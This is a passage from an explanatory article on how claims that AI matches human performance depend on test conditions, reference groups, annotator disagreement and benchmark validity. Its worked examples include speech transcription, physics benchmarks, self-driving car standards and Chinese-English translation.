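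The response format mattered at least as much. When Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options (up to five per question) on 192 of the questions, people's accuracy in the most favourable condition fell from 73.6% to 57.8%, and the models' accuracy fell by 18 to 26 points. A comparison between people and models is therefore valid only if both are given the same options.

A time limit can also make a test measure speed as well as the ability it is meant to test. The UK Biobank reasoning test, for example, allows two minutes for 13 questions, or about nine seconds each. Giving a machine the same two minutes would still favor the machine, because if it answers each question in a second it will finish in time, while people's scores will reflect the questions they didn't have time to answer.

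People may score poorly on a test because they lack a simple tool, such as a way to magnify the picture. V*, a benchmark on small details in large pictures, has a published human score of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even with unlimited time, the question in advance and only two options to choose from. They could not zoom in, and Kang and colleagues suspect that some of the targets were too small to make out on the screen. Across all ten benchmarks, there were 18 questions that at most half of the people could answer under the best conditions but that all eleven of the strongest models that read picture and question together got right. Nine of these came from V*. It would be premature to conclude from these questions that the models see better than people, since a magnifying tool might remove the difference.

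Few readers of benchmark reports could spot such a problem. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports, of which 49 had a human baseline. Only one of those 49 gave the screen resolution, and only one stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues used a language model to find the relevant passages, and one of them checked every entry by hand. Missing documentation prevents anyone from repeating the original studies, though, as they point out, it does not prove that those studies were careless. When they compared three published human scores with their own, theirs were within two points of one and 13 and 38 points below the others.

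The paper recommends showing people the question first, giving them unlimited time, and allowing zoom where small details matter. Of its four conditions, this one is closest to how most current models receive the task, and it produced the most agreement between people. The paper describes it as a standard reference and warns against treating it as the limit of human ability.

Testing people and machines under identical conditions can be unfair. Microsoft's transcribers and its 2016 machine worked from the same isolated clips, which put only the transcribers at a disadvantage. To find out how well people can perform, a researcher should let them work in the way that suits them, with ordinary aids and enough time. If the question is whether a machine can replace them, the test should copy the conditions of the job, including its deadlines. The two human scores will usually differ, and a machine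 that scores between them does at least as well as people do on the job but worse than they can do under better conditions.

### Educated adults, one ability at a time

Claims about general intelligence need a reference group that suits many tasks. Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They want a broad sample that also captures the abilities people normally develop through schooling and adult life. The people and the AI system would get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools.

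At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues require that human participants get whatever tools the system is expected to use, and they let the designer of each test decide which tools to allow. Giving both sides the same tools makes the comparison even, but it can change what the test measures. If both can search the internet, a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching.

They then divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and measure the system's percentile within the human sample on each. A system below the median on any faculty would have a significant weakness, and they expect it to struggle with at least some real work. They say a system above the median on all ten would match the abilities of at least half the sample.

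A system that scored exactly at the median on all ten faculties would outperform half the sample on each faculty, but most people would probably still beat it on at least one. If people's ten scores were unrelated, the chance that a given person would score below the system on every faculty would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The real share would be higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it would reach one half only if the same people were in the lower half on every faculty.

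The same arithmetic makes the standard stricter than it sounds, since most people would not score above the median on all ten faculties either. That is defensible for a claim that one system can stand in for people across all kinds of mental work, because an employer can assign each task to someone who is good at it. The standard would be too strict for a claim that the system resembles a typical person, who would fall below the median on some faculties.

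A general sample also contains few people with rare skills. An ability that one adult in 10,000 has would be absent from about nine in ten random samples of 1,000 people. Burnell and colleagues accept this, and say that even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions about the limits of human ability. They also don't specify a country or rates of pay for the human sample. The same machine could rank at different percentiles against representative samples from two countries with different schools.

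### The world population as a unit of measurement

Romero and colleagues go further and use everyone alive as the reference group. They give each test question a level

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

where *p* is the probability that a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world would answer correctly under exam conditions, and *B* is the factor by which the number of successful people shrinks from each level to the next. With *B* = 10, everyone can answer a question at level 0, one person in ten at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. If 2% of people can answer a question, then *p* = 0.02 and

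$$L = -\log_{10}(0.02) \approx 1.70$$

The logarithmic scale separates rare abilities more clearly than percentiles do. Performance that one person in a hundred can match is at the 99th percentile, and performance that one in ten thousand can match is at the 99.99th. They differ by less than one percentile point but by two levels on this scale.

A system that reliably answers questions at level 1.7 does something that 49 people in 50 cannot. But if the successful 2% are mainly people trained for that kind of work, such questions could be routine for them, and the system may be unremarkable by professional standards.

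The levels also depend on the version of the formula. Romero and colleagues' paper contains an older one, *L* = log_*B*(√*B*/*p*), which adds half a level and puts the same question at 2.20. Under that version, level 2 means about one person in 32 instead of one in a hundred.

The base matters more. It is the factor by which each step up in demand reduces the share of people who can solve a question. An existing set of rubrics rates questions on 18 kinds of demand and roughly assumes a base of ten for all of them. When Romero and colleagues fitted the base separately for different demands, it ranged from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. Of the people who can manage one level, about four in five can manage the next in spatial reasoning, but only about one in 32 can in volume. Equal levels on the two original scales would therefore be far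 from equally impressive. Some of the fits are unreliable, though. For social cognition, questions the rubrics rated harder came out easier, probably because there were few examples at the higher levels.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so *p* has to be estimated. Romero and colleagues take the success rate in a known sample and ask a language model to adjust it. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA, an international school test, could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The language model receives the question, that percentage and a description of the students, and estimates how many people worldwide would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health.

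They could not check such estimates against the true world figure, so they tested five language models on a smaller version of the problem, in which the models predicted a whole sample's success rate from that of one group within it, such as younger people or the students of one country. A natural comparison is to use the group's own success rate, unadjusted, as the prediction.

| Test | Method | Correlation with the true rates | Average error (percentage points) |
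|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning) | Language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 3 to 4 |
| ICAR (reasoning) | No adjustment | 0.95 | 7 |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | Language models | 0.53 to 0.71 | 12 to 16 |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | No adjustment | 0.83 | 13 |

On ICAR, the language models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, which children in dozens of countries take, the models' adjusted figures ranked questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted figures did. The comparison is approximate because the unadjusted figures are averages over groups, but that is unlikely to account for a drop from 0.83 to at most 0.71.

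The failures also had a pattern. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster of mostly Western countries, including the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02, or almost no relationship, for another that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that this shows the method is sensitive to cultural distance rather than randomly unreliable, and they expect better models and data to help. They may be right, but most of the world's people live outside the countries where the method worked best, so for now its estimates are weakest for the populations that matter most to a scale of the world population. The ICAR result offers limited reassurance, because its main samples had an average age of about 25 and each group was part of the total that the models had to predict.

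Even with perfect estimates, the world population would be an odd standard for performance. It includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this could make "human-level" easier for a machine to reach than if healthy, educated adults set the standard. They reply that the population only fixes the unit, much as the size of the Earth once fixed the metre, and that researchers could then place any group on the scale, such as students, nurses or machines. This is a good answer, but a developer who wants to claim human-level performance still has to decide which group to match.

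### The careful and competent driver

The law on self-driving cars instead sets the standard by an idealised person. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The relevant section has not yet come into force, but the government put draft principles out for consultation in June 2026.

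The consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three safety standards that the Law Commissions, Britain's law-reform bodies, considered. A vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The government chose the first and argues that it is stricter than the third, because average driving includes drunk, distracted and careless driving.

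The choice of drivers can determine whether an automated vehicle counts as safer than humans. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and that impaired, distracted or rule-breaking drivers cause 40 of them while covering a tenth of the distance. The remaining, careful drivers have 60 crashes over nine-tenths of the distance, so they would have about 67 over all of it. An automated vehicle that would have 80 crashes over the same distance is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful one. Under the draft principles, any data from human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which is the stricter comparison.

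By the same reasoning, evidence that a vehicle outperforms ordinary drivers does not settle whether it meets the standard. The consultation cites research by Waymo, an American driverless taxi operator, that found its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The government takes this as evidence that the vehicles perform better than the average driver, but notes that the findings cover only one company and do not include British roads.

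Nobody has measured how a careful and competent driver performs, and an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of one. The government declined to set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early deployments will be too small to test whether vehicles meet such a target, collision records are incomplete, and crash figures arrive only after the decision to allow a vehicle on the road. The draft instead describes good driving in terms of behaviour that examiners can assess beforehand, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather.

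This solution is practical, but it assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will also be as safe as careful drivers. The consultation warns that automated vehicles may drive differently from people and introduce different risks. A list of behaviours drawn from good human driving could miss a mistake that no competent person would make. The Act's second aim, safer roads overall, partly covers this, because the government must monitor the vehicles' performance once they are in use.

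The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the ideal driver, for automated lane-keeping systems, by the skill of someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner. Researchers could recruit such drivers, test them in the same situations as the machine and report a human baseline.

International rules give manufacturers more choice in how they define the human standard. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving, which requires systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a clarification that manufacturers should explain how they determine what such a driver would do, and that no single approach is presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore both meet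 the requirement after comparing their vehicles with quite different drivers.

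## When competent people disagree about the right answer

A parity claim depends on the people who write the reference answers as well as those who take the test. Two competent people often answer the same item differently. One of them may have made a slip, such as missing a word through inattention. They may follow different conventions, so that both hear "gonna" but one writes "going to". Or the item may be ambiguous, as when a recording is too unclear to tell whether a mumbled word is "in" or "and".

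People can correct slips by rechecking their answers, and shared written rules remove most differences in convention. Neither removes ambiguity, so a single reference answer for an ambiguous item is partly arbitrary.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express an annotator's departure from the truth as a sum:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

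Here *β* is the difficulty of item *j*, which can mislead anyone, and *ρ* is a steady tendency of annotator *i*, such as a lack of medical knowledge. The last term, *σ*, is a lapse on one occasion *t*, caused by tiredness or distraction. Their example of a difficult item is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. A personal habit of writing "going to" belongs under *ρ*. A researcher has to give the same person the same item twice to tell a habit from a lapse.

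### Disagreement over telephone speech

*Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010), a Linguistic Data Consortium study, covered three languages and five genres. In telephone transcripts, careful work more than halved the disagreement between transcribers, to just over 4% of words. Transcribers generally agreed more about planned speech than about spontaneous speech.

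Extra care would not remove much of the remaining 4%. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) reports that 95% of the differences between the careful transcripts were "judgment calls" about contractions, rapid or difficult speech, and disfluencies (stumbles, such as a repeated word or an abandoned start). The rest were plain mistakes, about one word in 500. Some judgment calls are about convention, such as how to spell a contraction, while others involve ambiguity, such as a rapid phrase that may be impossible to make out. Microsoft's system beat its transcribers on Switchboard by a tenth of a percentage point, about a fortieth of the disagreement between careful transcribers.

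Zayats and colleagues studied the errors on a larger scale, using corrections that researchers at Mississippi State University had made to older transcripts of the Switchboard collection. They compared both versions of 1,126 calls, some 1.3 million words in all. Treating the corrected version as the truth, they found that the older transcribers had missed 4.7% of the words, and that 3.2% of the words they wrote were wrong. Most of the wrong words were mishearings. Transcribers left words out four times as often as they added them. The added words often repaired the speaker's grammar, such as an "a" inserted before "nursing home" in "she had to be put in nursing home".

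Transcription errors of every kind, especially missed words, were more common around disfluencies than in fluent speech. Zayats and colleagues checked 453 sentences by hand and found that the older annotation had marked only 72% of the points where a speaker broke off. They suggest that listeners may use these stumbles to interpret what a speaker means without consciously noticing them. Somebody who hears "I I I" and writes "I I" has understood the speaker and even noticed the stumble, but is still marked as making one error.

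It is not always clear whether such an omission is a slip or a convention. The Mississippi State guidelines called for a more literal record, including "gonna" and half-spoken words, and the corrected transcripts contain about 2.5 times as many half-spoken words as the older ones. The Mississippi State project estimated that it had cut the error rate from about 10% to 2%. Zayats and colleagues, who did not count some differences of convention as errors, found that the two versions differed by only 5%. They add that the 10% may refer to an earlier release with more mistakes, so differences of convention may not explain the whole gap.

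### Scoring rules that outweigh the gap

Conventions also matter when a program compares the transcripts with the reference. When Mansfield and colleagues rescored Microsoft's transcripts, both Switchboard error rates rose by about a point, but the CallHome rates changed less evenly.

| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard: machine | Switchboard: people | CallHome: machine | CallHome: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
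| Microsoft's clean-up rules, all words pooled | 5.8 | 5.9 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Earlier figures that Mansfield and colleagues cite | 6.1 | 6.2 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Mansfield and colleagues' clean-up rules | 6.9 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 14.0 |

The middle row needs to be read with care. Stolcke and Droppo give 6.1% and 6.2% as averages over speakers, so someone who says ten words counts as much as someone who says a thousand. The CallHome figures also appear to be averages over speakers. The machine averaged 11.8% there without the two people who shared a telephone with a more talkative speaker, and including its rates of 37.5% and 64.7% for them raises the average to about 13.7%. So the averaging probably explains more of the machine's apparent move from behind people to ahead of them on CallHome than the clean-up rules do.

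Comparing the pooled figures with the rescored ones is safer. On Switchboard, the new rules raised both error rates by 1.1 points, about eleven times the gap between the machine and people. On CallHome, they raised the human rate by 2.7 points and the machine's by 1.9, so the machine's lead grew from 0.3 points to 1.1 even though neither transcript changed.

Mansfield and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier figures because the earlier study had not described its clean-up in detail. One likely difference is that they count a contraction such as "don't" as a single word, which shortens the Switchboard reference from about 21,400 words to 20,200. With the same number of errors, the shorter reference would raise the error rate only from 5.8% to about 6.1%, so other rules must account for most of the increase.

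Stolcke and Droppo adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to remove systematic differences from the reference, and acknowledge that this "effectively was 'cheating' for the benefit of the human transcribers". They also used a program to delete every "uh" and "um" from the machine's output, since under the NIST protocol such words could only add errors. Both adjustments are reasonable if the aim is to compare speech recognition rather than spelling. But a researcher who tunes the rules while consulting the reference transcripts can move either score by more than the gap between them, so it would be better to set the rules before scoring anyone.

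Stolcke and Droppo point out that transcribers who share a rule for unclear cases will agree more often, even if they understand the speech no better. Training in the reference guidelines may have helped IBM's transcribers in this way.

### What faulty reference answers do to a score

Suppose that a test consists of yes-or-no items, that the reference answer is wrong on a share *r* of them, and that the system is wrong on a share *s*. If the two sets of errors are independent, both answers are right with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) and both are wrong with probability *rs*. The system matches the reference in either case, because a yes-or-no item has only one wrong answer. The expected score is therefore

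$$A = (1-r)(1-s) + rs$$

With references that are wrong 5% of the time, the scores come out in a strange order.

| System | True accuracy (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 95 |
| Wrong on 5% of items, independently of the reference | 95 | 90.5 |
| Copies every mistake in the reference | 95 | 100 |

The formula covers the first two systems but not the third, which makes the same errors as the reference. This copying system scores five points higher than the perfect one and 9.5 points higher than an equally accurate one. Even without cheating, a system trained on answers by the same annotators may make some of the same errors, because it may have learned their bad habits along with their good ones.

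When an item has many possible answers, two independent mistakes rarely coincide, so the *rs* term is close to zero. A system that errs independently then cannot score much above 1 − *r*, however good it is. Similarly, in speech transcription, if two equally careful transcripts differ on about 4% of words and their errors are independent, each differs from an ideal transcript on about 2%. A perfect listener scored against one of them would therefore appear to get about 2% of words wrong. This is only a rough guide, because for many judgement calls no ideal transcript exists.

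Researchers often use the majority vote of several annotators as the reference, which reduces *r* but makes it harder to score the annotators. Suppose three people each answer 90% of yes-or-no items correctly, with independent errors, a machine is equally accurate, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Reference | One of the three people (%) | The machine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of the other two people | 82.0 | 82.0 |
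| Vote of all three people | 91.0 | 87.8 |

Suppose three people and a machine answer yes-or-no questions, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors, and the people's majority vote serves as the answer key, with ties broken at random. If a researcher scores each person against the other two but the machine against all three, the machine appears to win by 87.8% to 82.0%, because three voters produce a more accurate key than two. Scoring everyone against all three favours the people instead, since each person's own vote counts towards the key. The fair method is to leave out one person at a time, score that person and the machine against the same remaining votes, and average the results.

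### One answer or the spread of answers

When annotators disagree, researchers can adjudicate (have the annotators or a senior colleague settle on one answer) or keep the whole spread of answers as the standard. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues against treating all variation as noise. That practice assumes that every item has one true answer, but some questions are subjective and others have several plausible answers.

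Disagreement among competent people can distort claims that a machine matches human performance. Suppose they agree on 80 items of a 100-item test and split 60 to 40 on each of the rest. If the majority answer counts as correct, a typical person scores 92 (80 plus 60% of the other 20). A machine that always gives the majority answer scores 100. It would seem superhuman, but its lead would come only from predicting the more popular answer on the 20 disputed items.

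Keeping the spread of answers also preserves annotators' mistakes. If four people in ten misheard a word, a machine should get no credit for mishearing it 40% of the time. Reliable proportions also require many annotators per item, and some users need a single answer, as a court does from a transcript. Chew and colleagues offer two versions of their model and a statistical check of which better fits a given set of answers. One version assumes that all annotators aim at a single truth, and the other that each has their own, as might be the case when people judge whether a comment is hateful.

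When comparing people and machines, it seems best to adjudicate disagreements caused by slips, give both sides the conventions in advance, and accept more than one answer where careful people still differ. The speech protocol already accepts more than one answer on a small scale. Mansfield and colleagues' rules do not penalise a transcript for leaving out a half-spoken "t-" or for completing it as "the" or "those".

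### Judging research proposals

Some tasks have no answer key except expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for research on AI safety. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model is marked correct if it prefers the one that an experienced researcher preferred. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was correct on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

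The 77% comes from a long selection process. Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Their solo preferences agreed with those of researchers outside the partnership only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final test, they kept only pairs for which a researcher had a strongly confident preference after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart, and they used no proposal more than ten times.

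The 77% agreement rate applies only to pairs that one of the researchers found clear-cut. For research proposals in general, the rate in this experiment was close to 53%. A model could therefore score near 50% on an unselected set of pairs and do about as well as the experts.

Each reference answer is also one person's opinion, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92. A majority of the other researchers agreed on an answer for 79 of the pairs, and for 16 of those their answer differed from the reference. A model that always sided with this majority would therefore score only 80% on the 79 pairs. These disagreements do not explain Fable 5's result, though. It matched the reference on 64% of the pairs where the majority agreed with the reference and 56% of the 16 where the majority did not, which implies that it would have agreed with the majority on about 60% of the 79.

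The headline figure for human agreement is less reliable than it looks. Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. They think this slightly understates agreement, because some people mark more harshly than others. But four proposals appear ten times each, and without them human agreement falls to 70%, while Fable 5 scores 62%. That reduces Fable 5's deficit from 17 points to 8, based on only 52 pairs.

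Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal, which is a slip.
- 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A stricter scoring guide could impose a convention here, but it would not show that the convention was right.
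- 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings.

Disagreements about facts do not fit the scheme that works for speech. They have a right answer, but nobody knows it until someone runs the experiment. Where an experiment is feasible, its result would be a better reference than any panel's judgment.

The experiment also offers some support for adjudication. Agreement with outsiders was 68% when Baig and colleagues used the partners' scores after discussion, but 57% when they averaged the partners' solo scores, which was no better than the 59% for confident solo judgements. The partners could not have produced this gain merely by persuading each other, because the outsiders took no part in the discussion. Part of the gain may still come from researchers withdrawing their "strong confidence" from judgements that did not hold up in discussion.

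### When the machine corrects the experts

If an expert's solution is the reference, the expert scores 100% by definition, and a machine that avoids one of the expert's mistakes loses a mark. This problem arose in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which used 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, supplied by specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 of them.

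The AI system's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues counted several more of its answers as wrong. They then went back to the specialists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the specialist's corrected solution agreed with the system's. Even three such errors would mean that the specialists had solved only 94% of their own problems correctly at the first attempt, though they had chosen the problems and had no time limit.

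The other sources of disagreement also appeared. Two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so Chandra and colleagues widened the answer key to accept the choices the tested systems had made. A later system that made a different but equally legitimate choice could still be marked wrong. The one problem that Astra failed asks for an equation that reproduces a drawn curve, and its solution involves what Chandra and colleagues call "some play on the terms in the prompt". None of the five systems they tested solved it, and it is hard to say how much of that failure was due to the physics rather than the wording.

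These results show that the model can correct specialists on calculations of this kind, but they do not give a human baseline because no second group of physicists attempted the problems under the same conditions. An expert who rechecks a solution with the model's answer in hand may also be persuaded by a confidently stated wrong answer. A fresh derivation by someone who has seen neither answer would be safer.

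Faulty reference answers had already made AI models look worse at physics than they were. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by physicists of six benchmarks on which leading models had scored poorly. In the three that draw on published exercises, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures and found the model at fault in four. The rest came from faults in the questions, the reference answers or the grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope's tension because the model wrote *P*/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

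The corrected scores are much higher, but some rest on better evidence than others. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written problems about solids and other condensed matter, the auditors repaired 29 problems and dropped only one, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61% to 87%. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, the model's score rose from 47% to 79%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. Its number of right answers fell from about 95 to about 91, so nearly all of the gain came from removing questions it had failed.

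Removing questions from the benchmark is correct if they were faulty. But Ansari and colleagues audited only questions that the model had got wrong on every attempt, so ambiguous questions stayed in if the model happened to give the intended answer. If the auditors had also removed a quarter of the questions it got right, its score would have been about 73% instead of 79%. Both scores are far above the original 47%, so that figure was badly misleading either way. To find out how much too high the 79% is, auditors would have to check a random sample of the model's right answers as strictly as they checked its wrong ones.

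## What a narrow test can support

Even with sound reference answers and a fair choice of people, a score measures performance only on the items in the test, while the claim based on it is usually about an ability, such as transcribing conversation or translating news. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The same test can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. For example, Switchboard scores provide a fair amount of evidence about transcribing telephone calls between strangers, but very little about transcribing meetings.

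### From a score to a kind of work

Getting from "scored X on this test" to "can do this kind of work" takes several inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

| Inference | Evidence it needs | The position on Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| The score is right for these items | Checked reference answers, and scoring rules fixed in advance | Rescoring moved both error rates by a point but kept the near-tie |
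| New items of the same kind would give a similar score | Fresh items that neither the system nor its developers have met | Most of the speakers were in the training data, and researchers had used the calls for years |
| The score comes from the ability and not from a shortcut | Results for each item, and agreement with other tests of the same ability | Speakers who are hard for people are also hard for the machine |
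| The items cover the whole ability | A comparison of the items with everything the ability includes | Only strangers on a set topic, and error rates nearly double on calls between friends and relatives |
| The ability is enough for the work | Results from the work itself | Only a word error rate, which counts "not" and "uh" alike |

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) uses the standard names for the evidence in the last three rows. Content validity is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure, and criterion validity is how well its scores predict an outside result, such as performance on the job. Convergent and discriminant evidence show that its scores correlate strongly with scores on related tests and weakly with scores on unrelated ones.

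A total score can hide a shortcut. Task 15 of bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles, is supposed to test basic deduction. For example, if wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of? *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) groups these puzzles by which ones models tend to get right or wrong together. The three resulting clusters almost exactly match the animal in the answer. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" are in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" are in another. The logic is the same whichever animal is the answer, so models' scores probably differ partly because some models are more inclined to name certain animals.

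Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can have cruder flaws. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

Caban also argues that weaknesses at successive stages multiply. If a test keeps 70% of the valid signal when its tasks are written, 80% when software stands in for the users and 75% when the answers are marked, it keeps only 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% overall. He presents this as a heuristic, and the figures are hard to take literally because nobody has a unit for valid signal. Even so, careful marking cannot make a test valid if its tasks are wrong.

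### Familiar voices

IBM's researchers objected to the second inference from Switchboard, that the score would hold for new items. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* points out that 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. It adds that IBM's models are "very good at memorizing speech patterns seen during training". A recogniser trained on someone's voice has an advantage it would not have with a new customer.

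Stolcke and Droppo, replying for Microsoft, separated the results for the four of the 40 speakers who were not in their system's training data. They then split the results in the same way for the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the 40 speakers.

| Average error rate per speaker (%) | 36 speakers in the training data | 4 speakers not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Human transcribers | 6.0 | 7.7 |

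The machine did worse on the unfamiliar speakers, as IBM's objection predicts, but the transcribers did worse by almost the same amount, which familiarity cannot explain. Stolcke and Droppo conclude that the four unfamiliar speakers are harder to understand, and that the overlap has "no major effect" on error rates.

This is a clever use of the human scores, and it answers the simplest version of the objection. The machine's scores of 5.9% and 7.5% differ by 1.6 points, and the transcribers' differ by 1.7. If familiar voices had helped the machine a great deal, its gap should have been clearly larger than theirs. Anyone who saw only the machine's scores would have blamed the overlap for a gap that people show too.

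Four speakers are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from familiarity, because error rates vary widely between speakers and the machine's and the transcribers' rates for the same speaker are only partly correlated. Given the variation that Stolcke and Droppo report, the estimated benefit is about −0.1 points, with a margin of roughly 2.7 points either way. A benefit twenty times the machine's 0.1-point lead on Switchboard would be compatible with this evidence, so we cannot tell whether the machine would have kept its lead on strangers' voices. A more direct test would be to remove the 36 speakers from the training data, retrain the recogniser and rescore the same calls.

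### A test that developers know too well

A system can also become fitted to a test without training on it. Developers try many changes and keep the ones that improve the score, but some of those help only by luck. If a team tries 20 changes that make no real difference, and by chance each moves the score on this test about a tenth of a point up or down, the best of the 20 will typically look like an improvement of 0.19 points. That is larger than Microsoft's lead. By 2017 researchers had been comparing systems on the NIST calls from 2000 for many years, and each team also learned from the choices that had worked for others. Microsoft's penalty for writing "uh-huh" is a small example of this fitting, since it helped on the test calls but not on the separate tuning calls.

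IBM's researchers worried about this too, and reported results on four more sets of telephone calls that had not been used "in more than a decade". Together the sets have 408 speakers and about 215,000 words, ten times as many of each as the Switchboard half of the 2000 test. The table shows results for one of IBM's neural networks through a series of improvements.

| Test set | Error rate before (%) | Error rate after (%) | Reduction |
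|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (2000) | 8.0 | 7.2 | 10% |
| RT'02 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 12% |
| RT'03 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 12% |
| RT'04 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 8% |
| DEV'04f | 10.8 | 9.6 | 11% |

If IBM's latest improvements had suited only the Switchboard calls, the reduction in the first row would be larger than in the others. It is not, which is good evidence that the progress was real, though this evidence covers only one round of changes and not the years of choices before it.

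The same figures show how unrepresentative Switchboard was, since the improved network's error rate was a third to a half higher on the other four sets. People might also find those calls harder, but IBM measured human transcribers only on the two halves of the 2000 test. The additional sets can therefore show that the network improved, but not that it matched human performance.

### The same dispute over translation

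In March 2018 Microsoft claimed human parity in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) compared Microsoft's system with professional translators on random samples from a 2,001-sentence test set from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English version, and rated on a slider from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The best-rated system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5.

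Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference, and their system met that definition. They took more care than most, repeating the evaluation on the same sentences and on different ones, releasing all the ratings, and saying that the result need not hold for other languages or subjects. WMT's own human translation of the same sentences averaged only 62.1 in their ratings, so the machine tied with one set of human translations and clearly beat another.

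Within months, two groups used the released material to repeat the comparison. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that isolated sentences hid the machine's mistakes. The system had translated each sentence without using the rest of the article, and the crowdworkers had rated each sentence without it too. Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators, with an average of 13.7 years' experience, to choose between the human and machine versions, sometimes of single sentences and sometimes of whole articles. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese text, while others saw only the English and judged how well it read.

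| Judges' choices (%) | Human version | Machine version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 52 | 37 | 11 |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 51 | 32 | 17 |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 50 | 22 | 29 |

When judging the accuracy of single sentences, even professionals had no significant preference between the human and machine translations (they chose the human version 86 times out of 189, excluding ties). When judging whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version (104 out of 178). One article about a phone app shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", which each look passable in their own sentence but are inconsistent across the article.

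Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a fault in the test sentences themselves. WMT's translators had translated about half of the Chinese sentences from English, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the sentences first written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary, by 13% on one measure.

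Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the versions while seeing the neighbouring sentences. The human translation ranked significantly higher for text originally written in Chinese, while the machine translation ranked slightly but not significantly higher for text originally written in English. The professionals saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than the researchers did, and agreed with one another more, though we can't conclude much about professional translators in general from only two.

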